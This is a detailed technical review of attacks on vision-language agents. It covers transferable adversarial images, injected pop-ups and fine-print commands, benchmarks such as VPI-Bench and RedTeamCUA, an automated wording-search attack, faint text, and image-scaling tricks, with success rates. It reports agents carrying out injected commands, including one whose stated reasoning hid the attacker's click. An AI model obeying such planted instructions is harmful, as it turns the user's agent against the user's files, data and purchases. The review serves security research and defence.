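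The instructions tell GPT-4o to ignore fine details and check whether both captions have the same main subject. Ratings of 0.5 to 0.7 are for captions with the same subject but "different perspectives or missing details". So if the target was a cat on a sofa and the model described a photo of a television as a cat on a windowsill, the attack would probably count as a success. This is the first of the three levels of success set out earlier, in which the answer changes in roughly the direction the attacker wanted.

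The rule is lenient, but unrelated captions do not often reach 0.5. If they did, two weaker attacks in the same comparison, COA and AnyAttack, would have averaged more than 0.1% and 0.6% on the six older closed models.

A stricter similarity threshold greatly lowers the measured success rate. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced FOA-Attack, the predecessor of IAU-FOA. Wang and colleagues ran FOA-Attack on six closed models and reported how often the similarity rating passed each of five thresholds.

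| Closed model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 52.4% | 43.1% | 24.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.6% | 12.6% | 8.9% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 46.9% | 26.9% | 19.7% | 8.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 32.1% | 16.4% | 11.0% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 50.7% | 32.2% | 25.3% | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Claude 4.7 | 59.1% | 38.5% | 29.2% | 15.8% | 3.6% |
| Average | 47.9% | 29.8% | 22.9% | 11.9% | 2.7% |

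The average falls by more than half between 0.5 and 0.7, and by a factor of 18 between 0.5 and 0.9. PRAF-Attack is stronger, but its average on these six models also falls, from 75.1% at 0.5 to 47.9% at 0.7 and 9.6% at 0.9.

The last column probably makes the attacks look weaker than they are. A rating of 0.9 requires captions that are almost identical in meaning, and even two captions that a model writes for the same unaltered photo may not always get that rating from the judge. Without a baseline for such pairs, it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the attack failing. The 0.7 column is a better guide to how often the closed model mistook the photo for the target, because the judge's instructions describe 0.7 as the same subject with the core meaning aligned.

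Even the 0.9 column does not measure whether the text matches exactly. A terminal command or web address has to be correct to the character, so a caption that means nearly the same thing would be useless to the attacker.

VisInject, another test of crafted images, reports both kinds of effect on one small vision-language model. The attack affected every output, but only 0.41% of the outputs contained the attacker's target. Counting only affected outputs would have given the attack a 100% success rate. Results from one small model are weak evidence about large closed models.

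Differences in scoring explain much of the conflict between the 2024 and 2026 results, though probably not all of it. Schaeffer and colleagues needed the second model to do something it was trained not to do, while the feature-matching papers need it only to describe what its encoder passes on. But the methods also improved between 2024 and 2026. Schaeffer and colleagues say that limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks, and that other ways of optimizing might have changed their findings. They also stress that they do not claim transferable attacks are impossible. None of these studies scored the same images both ways on the same closed models, which would separate the two explanations.

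### Why an exact command may be harder

One hypothesis is that an exact command is harder to transfer because so few outputs count as success. An image classifier with 1,000 categories has only 1,000 possible answers, so a picture it no longer labels as a panda must get one of the other 999 labels.

If a vision-language model's vocabulary holds 100,000 tokens, the number of different 20-token strings is

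100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

and an exact 20-token command is one of them. A judge that accepts any caption about a cat accepts an enormous number of strings, so a rough push in the right direction is enough. An attacker who needs one particular string has to get every token right.

Small drops in per-token probability compound over a string of that length. For illustration, if an image gives each of 20 target tokens a probability of 0.99 on the surrogate, the surrogate writes the whole string about 82% of the time. If the image transfers well but the probability falls to 0.9 per token on the closed model, that model writes the string about 12% of the time. At 0.7 per token, it does so about 0.08% of the time, even though the image still strongly affects it.

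The number of possible strings cannot be the whole explanation. A closed model asked to repeat a 20-token sentence will do so nearly every time, although that sentence is also only one of 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings. Success depends on whether the input specifies which string to write in a way the model can interpret. Printed words do this for every capable model, but a pixel pattern tuned to one model may mean nothing to another.

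Each token also depends on the ones before it. Once a model has written the first half of a familiar command, the second half becomes likely, so the loss per token should shrink as the string goes on.

In their 2024 study, Schaeffer and colleagues trained their images on specific answers but did not require those answers word for word. Any harmful and useful reply raised the score, so a very large number of outputs would have counted, yet the images still failed to transfer. Jailbreaks may also be harder to transfer because models share no training on what a jailbreak image looks like. Every vision-language model learns to write about a cat when it sees a cat's features, but no ordinary photo makes a model drop its safety training.

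A direct test would send images built for targets of 1, 5, 10 and 20 tokens to the same closed models and check whether success falls with length as the hypothesis predicts. None of the studies described here does this, but their results are consistent with commands being hard to transfer. On two closed models, the images that Seip and Hein built to attract an agent's attention did little better than clean photos. In a direct comparison with readable commands, described in the next section, transferred gradient attacks scored 0%.

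### Other reasons an image may not transfer

**The closed model's encoder may differ from the surrogates.** M-Attack, FOA-Attack and M-Attack-v2 originally used only CLIP encoders as surrogates. When Wang and colleagues added the encoders from InternVL3-1B and DINOv2, success rose on all six open models they tested. All three attacks gained the most on InternVL3-78B, a much larger model from the same family as InternVL3-1B. M-Attack's success rate there rose from 43.1% to 66.1%, a gain of 23 points, compared with 7.5 to 11.4 points on the other five models.

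An attacker's surrogate helps most against models that resemble it. Companies do not publish the encoders inside GPT, Claude or Gemini, which may be why the same attack has such different results on them. In the August 2026 tests, MPCAttack succeeded 25.0% of the time on GPT-5.6 Luna and 71.3% of the time on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Newer models are not always harder to attack. FOA-Attack did far worse on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o, but somewhat better on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6.

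**The link between encoder and language model may differ.** Sharing an encoder did not help the jailbreak images of 2024 transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues give most weight to their results on two-stage models, which had the same encoder, language model and initial connecting network as the models under attack. Only the order of training differed, and that was enough to stop transfer. They conclude that how a model feeds the encoder's output into the language model is critical.

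This could also explain why feature matching transfers better. A feature-matching attack optimizes the image to produce vectors that a real picture would produce, and any working connecting network has to pass those on correctly. An image optimized through a whole model can exploit peculiarities of that model's connecting network that other networks won't share.

**The attacker may have too much freedom.** Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest this explanation. Text attacks on language models, which do sometimes transfer, search over about 20 tokens, or at most roughly 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. (This counts possible inputs, whereas the 10¹⁰⁰ in the previous section counts possible outputs.) A 512 by 512 pixel image allows around 10 to the power of 2,000,000 combinations. With that many options, the attacker can find an image that happens to work only on the models used in the search. This would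 also explain why jailbreaking eight models at once took no more steps than jailbreaking one.

The feature-matching images more likely transfer better because of the varied copies and encoders used to make them, which rule out solutions that work only under one set of conditions. The size of the search space cannot by itself explain their advantage, since they transfer even though a 224 by 224 picture in which each value may move by up to 16 in either direction still allows roughly 10 to the power of 229,000 versions.

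**The closed system may process the image first.** A company's software may resize, crop or compress a picture before the encoder receives it, and the attacker usually doesn't know exactly how. Even mild smoothing weakens the IAU-FOA attack, though it doesn't stop it. When Jia and colleagues replaced each pixel with the median of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, the attack's average success on six closed models fell from 85.5% to 60.5%.

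This problem is worse for agents because the crafted picture is only part of the input. The altered photo was the entire image in the feature-matching tests, but on the shop page it would be one thumbnail in a screenshot, surrounded by rival products and prices. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels covers about 64 of the 1,488 patches in the shrunken Claude screenshot described earlier, or roughly 4%. The published rates don't measure transfer in that setting.

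### Could a wrong impression be enough?

A seller doesn't always need to make the agent output an exact string. An agent that compares products may act on its interpretation of a photo and write a valid click itself. Suppose the user asks for a television with a stand, and the seller's television has none. If the photo's vectors resemble those of a television on a stand, the agent could choose the listing, and the parser would accept the click.

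Misperception is more dangerous in an agent than in a chatbot because an agent can act on its mistake, while a chatbot only produces a wrong caption. Causing a misperception also avoids the obstacle described in the previous sections, since the attacker only needs the model to misread the screen, and many different wordings of that misreading would lead to the same click.

The feature-matching results are only indirect evidence for this kind of harm because the tests paired unrelated pictures. The source photos came from a 2017 competition on adversarial images, and the targets came from MSCOCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. A seller would want a much smaller change, making a model see one television as a better one. The scoring rule cannot detect this, because a model would probably describe both photos as a television, and the judge would score the pair above 0.5 before anyone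 altered a pixel.

It is unclear whether the smaller change would be easier. Jia and colleagues found that successful attacks had slightly more similar source and target pictures than failed ones, with average CLIP similarities of 0.475 and 0.466 on closed models, but they warn that this doesn't show that similarity causes success. A small change also gives the attacker a more precise goal, and the stricter thresholds suggest that these attacks are weak on precise goals.

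The agent also reads product titles, prices and specifications as text, separately from the photo. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o acted on only about a third of the attacker's false captions. If the same share applied to IAU-FOA's average of 66.7%, about 22% of attempts would succeed. That guess is probably too high, because Wu and colleagues' attacker could put any words into the caption, while a feature-matched photo can only suggest a different subject.

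Misperception is also a poor way to get an agent to do something unrelated to its task. Believing that a photo shows a cat gives the agent no reason to open a terminal or send an email. An attacker could try using a picture of a written command as the target, so that the closed model would see a television photo as a page of instructions. But Wang and colleagues report that PRAF-Attack struggles when the target picture holds dense, complex text and the original photo has strong contrasting textures. They say this is because small print has no clear overall layout for the early, coarse stages of the search to copy.

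A low success rate per picture gives users limited protection, at least when the attacker only needs to give the agent a wrong impression, because the seller can open an account with the same commercial model, test several versions of the photo and upload the one that works. PRAF-Attack passed the 0.7 threshold on GPT-5.4 in 31.8% of attempts. If attempts were independent, ten pictures would give at least one success about 98% of the time, after less than 20 minutes of computing. Real attempts with the same photo and target would not be fully independent, and the seller would still have to reproduce the agent's screen closely enough for the test results to carry over.

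## How readable commands redirect an agent

The seller can skip the pixel search and print a command in the product photo. But agents often read such a command and carry on with the user's task.

### Why printed words can act as an instruction

The software around a model labels most of the text it sends, using special markers to separate the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the results of tools. A screenshot gets a single label, even when it shows the user's draft email, the shop's prices and the seller's printed line. The model has to infer from position and style who wrote each one, and the seller can choose a style that looks official.

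Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, measured how readily models follow instructions shown in a picture. They first gave six models a single harmless instruction, such as to reply with a particular word. The models followed it nearly every time, whether it came as typed text or as a picture of text.

The researchers then gave each model two conflicting instructions, one typed and one in a picture. They tested 21 such pairs in both orders. Every model favoured the typed instruction, by a factor of about 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 300 for Kimi-K2.6. An agent's user normally types the request, so a printed command that contradicts it is at a disadvantage.

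Zhang, Baroian and colleagues think commands in images succeed less often than typed ones because models learn to follow instructions mainly from typed examples, while pictures appear in training mostly as things to describe. To test this, they compared four open models before and after instruction training, giving each one documents with an injected command, once as text and once as an image. For InternVL3.5-1B, training raised the success rate of typed commands from 14.3% to 90.5%, while the rate for commands in images stayed at 0%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the typed rate rose from 2.4% to 69.0% and the image rate from 0% to 4.8%. The other two models showed the same pattern less clearly.

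A second experiment suggests that the disadvantage may shrink. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on only harmless instructions shown as images, and the success rate of commands in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. They warn that training a model to operate graphical interfaces could have the same effect. An agent has to act on some of what it reads on a screen, such as a form's request for a delivery date.

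A printed command that fits the user's request, or seems to, doesn't have to override it. Most of the attacks below work by avoiding a conflict with the request.

### Pop-ups that repeat the user's request

An early method was to present the attacker's goal as the user's own. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) added pop-ups to the screens of agents in two test environments. OSWorld has desktop tasks, and VisualWebArena has the websites on which Wu and colleagues built their benchmark. Each pop-up had a headline summarizing the user's request, a line saying where to click and a fake button. Agents built on five commercial models of the time clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared.

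The researchers discarded each click, so it had no consequences. Their success rate measures how often an agent would fall for the attack, but not how much harm would follow.

Agents clicked a blank pop-up in less than 4% of steps in a control test, which showed that the words were responsible. The headline mattered too, but it gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage because it used the user's request, which an advertiser wouldn't usually know. When a language model guessed the request from the screen instead, the click rate fell from 93.3% to 53.9% for an OSWorld agent that saw only screenshots, and from 62.1% to 8.0% on VisualWebArena.

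An attacker needs no knowledge of the user to show a fake virus warning, yet the screenshot agent on OSWorld clicked on one in 90.0% of steps. The agent on VisualWebArena did so in only 1.1%. That agent also received a written description of the pop-up, and Zhang, Yu and Yang suspect that its training on text made it avoid the warning.

The attack mostly failed when the agent already had an obvious next step. If the user had asked a question and the page showed the answer, the agent tended to give it. If the user had named a familiar tool, such as the terminal, the agent tended to use it.

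In some successful attacks, the agent's written reasoning looked normal. One agent wrote that it would click on the departure city in a flight search, but then gave the coordinates of the attacker's pop-up. A person or program checking only the reasoning would have missed the attack.

Counting clicks by step can also hide how many tasks an attack affects. Zhang, Yu and Yang tested a defence that told the agent at every step to ignore pop-ups, and then reworded the pop-up slightly. The agent clicked the pop-up in only 10.4% of steps, but at least once in 44% of tasks. A weak attack has more chances to succeed when the agent works for longer.

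### Commands in the fine print

A command can also gain credibility from the text around it. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) modified pages from 19 real websites, including airline, health and government service sites. For each of 39 tasks, they built six versions, each with a different kind of deception, for 234 pages in total.

In the fine-print version, a privacy policy appeared before the agent could finish its task. The policy contained a command and a plausible reason for it, such as the need to verify the user's identity. The attack succeeded if the agent obeyed, for instance by opening a phishing page and entering personal data that the task did not require. In a simpler version, the page had an extra form field for irrelevant information, such as a credit score.

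| Who did the task | Fine print succeeded | Extra form field succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (OpenAI's agent) | 17.9% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.0% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.0% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.4% | 76.9% |
| 39 people | 89.7% | 74.4% |

For five of the six agents, the same kind of request worked much better inside a policy than as a bare field. Chen, Ma and colleagues argue that agents give every sentence on a page similar weight, so they read a clause in a policy as carefully as a button. People mostly skip policies, and 38 of the 39 participants accepted one that contained a malicious clause.

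The human figures need some caution. Participants acted as invented characters with invented data, so carelessness had no consequences for them. The fine-print attack counted as successful against people if they accepted the policy and then entered inappropriate data, which differs from the rule for agents. The paper's text and table also give different figures for how often people fell for two of the other deceptions.

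Operator's rate was low partly because it often stopped before finishing. It completed only 48.7% of the tasks on the fine-print pages, while the other agents completed between 74% and 97%.

The study describes all its agents as working from screenshots, but Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 accept only text. They must have received the policy as page text, so their results measure the effectiveness of text injection rather than of commands printed on the screen.

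### Longer attacks on shops, inboxes and chats

Cao and colleagues tested whether readable commands could make agents finish harmful tasks longer than a pop-up click or form entry, such as uploading a private file and then deleting it. Their benchmark, VPI-Bench, has 306 cases on imitations of five platforms, with 219 targeting computer-use agents and 87 targeting browser agents. The command appeared in a pop-up on the shopping, hotel and news sites, and in an email or chat message on the other two.

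The table shows how often each agent completed the attacker's task, averaged over three runs.

| Platform | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser | GPT-5, browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4.4% | 31.7% | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| Booking.com | 12.2% | 36.7% | 98.3% | 84.2% |
| BBC News | 0.0% | 16.7% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Messenger | 51.3% | 46.2% | 16.7% | 76.7% |
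| Email | 44.9% | 37.2% | 36.7% | 50.0% |

In the benchmark, attacks succeeded up to 51% of the time against computer-use agents and up to 100% against browser agents. Both figures come from small sets of cases, 13 on Messenger for the 51% and 19 on Amazon for the 100%, with each case run three times.

Cao and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of agent to the defences in Anthropic's computer-use system, which the open-source browser framework lacks. Those defences probably explain some of the gap, but the browser agents could also read the attack in the page's HTML. DeepSeek-V3, which cannot see pictures, completed the attacker's task in 79.0% of the Amazon cases. Models are also most inclined to follow instructions they receive as typed text. The two kinds of agent faced different cases too, and on Messenger, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more vulnerable as a computer-use agent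 than as a browser agent.

Differences between platforms help explain why commands work. On the imitation BBC site, the user asked for a summary of the day's news. Uploading a file is unrelated to that task, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized the pop-up as an attack in 66.5% of cases. In the email tests, neither Claude model recognized more than 16% of the attacks.

Cao and colleagues ran the same attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro and changed only the user's request. The agent attempted the malicious task in 96.7% of runs when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in 16.7% when the user asked for a summary of them. Sending a document is a normal part of answering an email, so the attacker's request to send one looked like part of the job.

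For the television seller, a command to open a different product page would probably work better than one to search the user's computer for bank details, because opening a product page resembles shopping. It is also less harmful, so attackers face a trade-off between plausibility and damage.

### When the user wants the agent to follow a page

The trade-off weakens when the user asks the agent to do what a page says. Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *RedTeamCUA*, built a test around such requests. A user asks the agent to install a program, change a setting or set up a project using advice it finds online. The agent has to treat some of the page as instructions, and it is hard to decide which parts.

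The test environment combines a virtual Ubuntu desktop with private copies of three web services: a discussion forum, a team chat and a file-sharing site. Commands from the web can damage the virtual computer without risk to real users or sites. The attacker may only write where an ordinary user could, such as in a forum comment, and cannot see the user's request. The comment mixes genuine installation steps with a harmful one and claims the harmful step is necessary.

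The benchmark combines nine user goals with 24 attacker goals. Each pair has four versions, because the user's request can be vague or detailed and the attack can be written in plain language or code, which makes 864 cases. The attacker's goals include copying private files to the web, deleting files and disabling services. Scripts check whether the harm happened. An attack counts as successful if it works in at least one of three runs, which gives higher success rates than averaging over the runs would.

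In most tests, prepared actions took the agent directly to the page containing the command. Liao and colleagues did this because some agents never found the page, and failing to reach it doesn't show that an agent can resist the command. Under these conditions, GPT-4o attempted the harmful task in 92.5% of cases and completed it in 66.2%. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted it in 64.4% and completed it in 42.9%.

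Operator completed 7.6% of the attacks. It pauses to ask for confirmation before important actions and when it detects an injection, and the researchers counted those pauses as blocked attacks. When they assumed that an inattentive user approved everything, the rate rose to 30.9%.

Agents were worst at stealing files, which takes several steps. No agent completed a theft on the forum or the file-sharing site, although GPT-4o attempted one in 88.3% of the forum cases. Overall rates were highest on the chat service. Liao and colleagues suggest that agents may trust a direct message more than a public comment, and sending data through a chat also looks natural.

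They then ran 50 cases from beginning to end, with the agent starting at the desktop and navigating on its own. They read the logs to see why each attack failed.

| Agent | Never reached the command | Ignored or recognized it | Tried and failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 3 | 7 | 25 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 24 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 38 of 46 |
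| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 of 50 |

Attacks succeeded equally often against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, but for different reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got lost or failed partway through the harmful task. Opus 4.6 reached the command every time and either recognized it as an attack or carried it out. Opus 4.5 was nearly as capable as Opus 4.6 but recognized only three attacks, and attacks against it succeeded 83% of the time.

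Clumsiness protected the earlier agents, but that protection disappeared within a few model generations. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 because it detected more attacks, though Anthropic's newer models may perform differently.

These rates don't describe a typical page, because Liao and colleagues chose the 50 cases where attacks had worked best in earlier tests. When they placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly at the command, it failed all 50, compared with 42.9% of the full set.

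### Repeat-After-Me: searching for the right words

The attackers in VPI-Bench and RedTeamCUA write their text only once. An attacker who can send pictures to the same commercial model can do better by trying many versions and keeping the best. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai et al., 2026) automates this search and compares the result with crafted images.

Their attacker controls only one picture and cannot change the user's request, the developer's instructions, the list of tools or the earlier conversation. The attacker has only black-box access to the model but, in the main tests, knows the user's request.

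The picture is a scanned document, and the user asks an ordinary question about it. There are 100 such tasks for each of two goals:

- *Revealing private data.* The developer's instructions contain facts about an invented person and tell the model not to disclose them. The attack succeeds if the reply contains the particular fact the attacker wants.
- *Calling a tool.* The model has access to a tool, such as one that pays a bill, and may use it only if the user's request requires it. The attack succeeds only if the model calls the exact tool with the exact arguments, in the format that the software would execute.

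Earlier readable attacks usually describe a goal and try to get the model to pursue it instead of the user's. Chen, Tsai and colleagues put the desired output in the picture and ask the model to include it in the reply. The model can do this and still answer the user's question, so the two requests conflict less. When the attacker wants a secret they don't know, the text only steers how the reply starts, and the model tends to fill in the rest.

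An automated search then improves the wording:

1. An attacker model, Claude Opus 4.6, proposes 32 versions of a short line of text.
2. A program prints each version at the top of the document.
3. The target model receives each picture with the user's question and replies.
4. A judge, also Claude Opus 4.6, scores each reply from 1 to 10 according to how close it came to the goal.
5. If no reply reached the goal, the best version becomes the starting point for the next round.

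The search stops after 50 rounds, or up to 1,600 queries per task. The researchers also keep a library of wordings that worked before, so later searches have a stronger starting point. The judge only guides the search, and fixed rules decide whether the final attack succeeded.

The researchers compared the method with four others. ARE, Wu and colleagues' attack on CLIP models, optimizes pixels on surrogate models, as does TransferEns, which the researchers built themselves. CoTTA does too, but steers the pixels towards a picture of the written command. LangVPI prints a plain-language command in the style of VPI-Bench. The table gives success rates for tool calls on five of the six target models.

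| Target model | ARE | TransferEns | CoTTA | LangVPI | Repeat-After-Me |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 10% | 18% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 24% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

On the sixth model, the open InternVL3.5-38B, Repeat-After-Me succeeded 85% of the time and LangVPI 1%. Repeat-After-Me extracted private data at least 90% of the time on the three commercial models and at least 82% on the open ones. LangVPI never extracted private data from a commercial model.

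The gradient attacks ARE and TransferEns scored 0% on every model and both goals, but CoTTA, also a gradient attack, reached 10% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues also attacked a simulation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, connected to a public channel on the chat service Discord. They tried to make the agent overwrite a settings file that it loads at every launch, so that one success would affect later sessions. OpenClaw warns its model not to trust messages from strangers. Text messages alone succeeded in 0% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 32% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a text message combined with a picture succeeded in 90% and 100%, respectively.

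This seems to conflict with the finding that models favour typed instructions. One possible reason is that OpenClaw surrounds typed messages with warnings, which makes that channel harder to exploit. The two attacks also used different wordings, so the image may not explain the whole difference in their results.

The researchers then sent one of the pictures, with a text message, to a real OpenClaw agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent changed its settings file and, after a follow-up message, downloaded and ran a script. This meets the third definition of success, in which the harm actually happens, but it is a single demonstration.

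### How far to trust the comparison

Chen, Tsai and colleagues compared their method with rival methods they had set up themselves, and only their own learned from the target's replies. Adding the parts of their method one at a time shows how much of its advantage came from the search.

| Version of the attack | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangVPI | 0% | 9% | 18% |
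| New wording, one attempt | 4% | 6% | 32% |
| With the library | 6% | 6% | 75% |
| With the full search | 47% | 47% | 85% |

On the two most resistant models, nearly all of the success came from the search. A single readable command succeeded between 0% and 9% of the time, close to the 0% of the gradient attacks. The search needed a median of 17 rounds on Claude Opus 4.7, or roughly 540 queries. An attacker who couldn't query those models would gain little by using words instead of pixels, except the ability to reuse text from another search.

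The gradient attacks had one attempt per task. A method that works once in a thousand attempts would probably score 0 out of 100, but it would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,600 independent attempts. Attempts with similar pictures aren't independent, and no experiment here shows that gradient attacks succeed even once in a thousand attempts. But a comparison with equal numbers of queries would be fairer.

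The goals also favor text attacks, because words can spell out an exact tool call. The comparison left out IAU-FOA and PRAF-Attack, the strongest feature-matching attacks. The comparison shows that pixel attacks rarely transfer exact commands, but it doesn't measure how often they would make an agent pick the wrong television.

TransferEns is the most informative of the losing methods because it optimized for the exact output and had several advantages. The researchers let it change the pixels without limit, and two of its three surrogates, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-4B, were small relatives of the target models Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B. It still scored 0% on both of these targets. Schaeffer and colleagues reported similar failures to transfer jailbreaks in 2024. They suggested that too much freedom leads to images that only work on the surrogates. That might also be true here, in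 which case a tighter limit could have helped.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues attached the picture to the user's message, but a computer-use agent's screenshots normally arrive as tool output, which developers train models to trust less than user messages. The researchers expect their attack to be weaker when the picture arrives this way, but they didn't test it.

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues did test pictures that arrived as tool output, in a banking simulation. They pooled the results of two automated searches and of seven experts who spent 144 hours attacking, and counted a case as a successful attack if any attempt worked. Attacks succeeded in 11.9% of cases against Claude Opus 4.7 and 16.7% against GPT-5.5, far below 47%. This fits the prediction, although the tasks and wordings also differed. Attacks on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded in 97.8% of cases, so the choice of model can matter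 more than the channel.

### Reusing the text on other models

An attacker who can't query the user's model can run the search on another model and reuse the text. The lines that Chen, Tsai and colleagues optimized for tool calls on Claude Opus 4.7 had success rates of 20% on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

They also state that 43% of the lines that worked on Claude worked on GPT-5.5, and 46% on Gemini. The GPT-5.5 figure fits, since 20 is about 43% of 47. The Gemini figure doesn't, because 46% of 47 successes is about 22, while the table reports 39. The Gemini result is somewhere between 22% and 39%, depending on which account is right.

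Both figures are much higher than the transfer rate of crafted images in the same test, where only CoTTA had any success with tool calls. IAU-FOA's higher rates on closed models measure only whether captions had roughly the right subject, whereas the finished text that triggered an exact action in one commercial model also triggered it in another.

The text also transferred to other tasks. When the researchers printed a line on a different document and asked a different question, it still worked 30% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The television seller would need text that transfers across both models and tasks, because the seller knows neither the user's model nor the exact request. None of these studies measured that combination.

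They also did not test the optimized text in a thumbnail on a crowded page. On the documents, the line ran across the top of the picture. Moving it to the centre cut the success rate from 47% on both models to 18% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 0% on GPT-5.5. Faint text failed on both models, which matters for attacks that try to hide words from people.

Small type was also a problem. If the seller's photo is 300 pixels wide, a line of 60 characters leaves 5 pixels for each character, so the type is about 10 pixels high. At that height, the attack's success rate on documents was 9% against Claude Opus 4.7 and 13% against GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less sensitive to size, and the attack still succeeded 76% of the time at that height. The seller could break the command into several lines of larger type, but shoppers would then be more likely to notice it.

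## Attacks that combine hidden text and pixel manipulation

Some attacks change the pixels of a written command to hide it from people while keeping it readable to the model. Where these attacks fall between crafted images and readable injections depends on whether a person can read the message and whether the model reads it as words.

| | The model reads it as words | The model does not |
|---|---|---|
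| A person can read it | A command printed in a product photo | Sideways or very small text that the model cannot make out |
| A person would miss it | Faint text, or text that appears only when software shrinks the image | A feature-matched photo, which makes the model see a different object |

Most of the attacks below belong in the bottom left cell. Some use gradients from other models, but none needs the gradients of the model under attack.

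### Faint text in a screenshot

Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, lets a user take a screenshot of a web page and ask an assistant about it. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that they had hidden commands in an image by writing them in faint light blue on yellow. When the user took a screenshot, Comet recovered the words and passed them to its model without separating them from the user's question. The commands told the assistant to misuse its browser tools.

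Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, and their published demonstration did not include a success rate. They could not tell whether Comet's model read the words directly from the image or a text-recognition program extracted them first. If a program extracted them, the model would have received the command as typed text, which models follow more readily than text in pictures.

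Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, measured how faint the letters can be. Zhu's method finds the most evenly coloured part of a photo and shifts every pixel under the letters by the maximum amount allowed, called the perturbation budget. Zhu added text to 500 photos of cats and dogs, telling the model to name a particular wrong breed, then asked Llava-Next-72B, an open model, to choose from four breeds. The table shows how often it chose the breed named in the text.

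| Largest change to a pixel value | Faint text | Best transferred gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 out of 255 | 37.6% | 7.8% |
| 16 out of 255 | 65.4% | 11.8% |
| 32 out of 255 | 76.6% | 12.6% |

The best gradient attack had the advantages of optimizing against the same vision encoder that the target model uses and being able to alter the picture after the model's resizing step. But Zhu used simple gradient attacks built on one small surrogate, so recent methods that combine several encoders would probably narrow the gap. Zhu also tried several font sizes and repeat counts for the text and reported the best results.

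A model can read a command without obeying it. In a preliminary test on one photo of a tiger, Zhu added plainly visible text telling the model to say "Hello" instead of describing the picture. Every model could read the text. Llava-Next-72B and the commercial models followed the instruction, but the open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters did not.

Results on commercial models vary. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in everyday photos, and their best configuration succeeded 64% of the time on GPT-4-turbo. But when Chen, Tsai and colleagues made their optimized text faint, it failed on the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

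### Text that appears when the image shrinks

An attacker can also hide a message in pixels that matter only when software shrinks the image. In the grid on the left, each dot is a light pixel (value 200) and each # is a black pixel (value 0).

```
Original, 9 by 9          Shrunk, 3 by 3

. . . . . . . . .         # # #
. # . . # . . # .         . # .
. . . . . . . . .         . # .
. . . . . . . . .
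. . . . # . . . .
. . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .
. . . . # . . . .
. . . . . . . . .
```

To shrink the picture by a factor of three, the software turns each block of 3 by 3 pixels into one pixel. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps the centre pixel of each block and discards the other eight. The attacker has changed only 5 of the 81 pixels. They look like stray specks in the original, but they form a letter T in the shrunken picture.

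Area scaling averages each block instead. A block with one black pixel becomes (8 × 200 + 0) / 9, or about 178, so the T is only slightly darker than its background of 200. Two other common methods fall in between. Bilinear scaling blends the four pixels nearest each sampling point, and bicubic scaling blends the nearest 16, giving some much more weight than others. When the scaling factor is an odd whole number, the sampling point lands exactly on a pixel, and bilinear scaling keeps only that pixel unless the software smooths the image first.

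The attacker can find the smallest change Δ that turns a harmless image *S* into a chosen small image *T*:

minimize over Δ: ‖Δ‖²

subject to ‖scale(*S* + Δ) − *T*‖∞ ≤ ε, with every pixel value between 0 and 255

Here ε limits how far the shrunken picture may differ from *T*, not how far the original may change. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) point out in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that this problem does not involve a model. The attacker needs only the scaling method and output size, and can work out both by sending test images. The attack would work even against a model immune to adversarial examples, because the model receives a genuine picture of the attacker's content.

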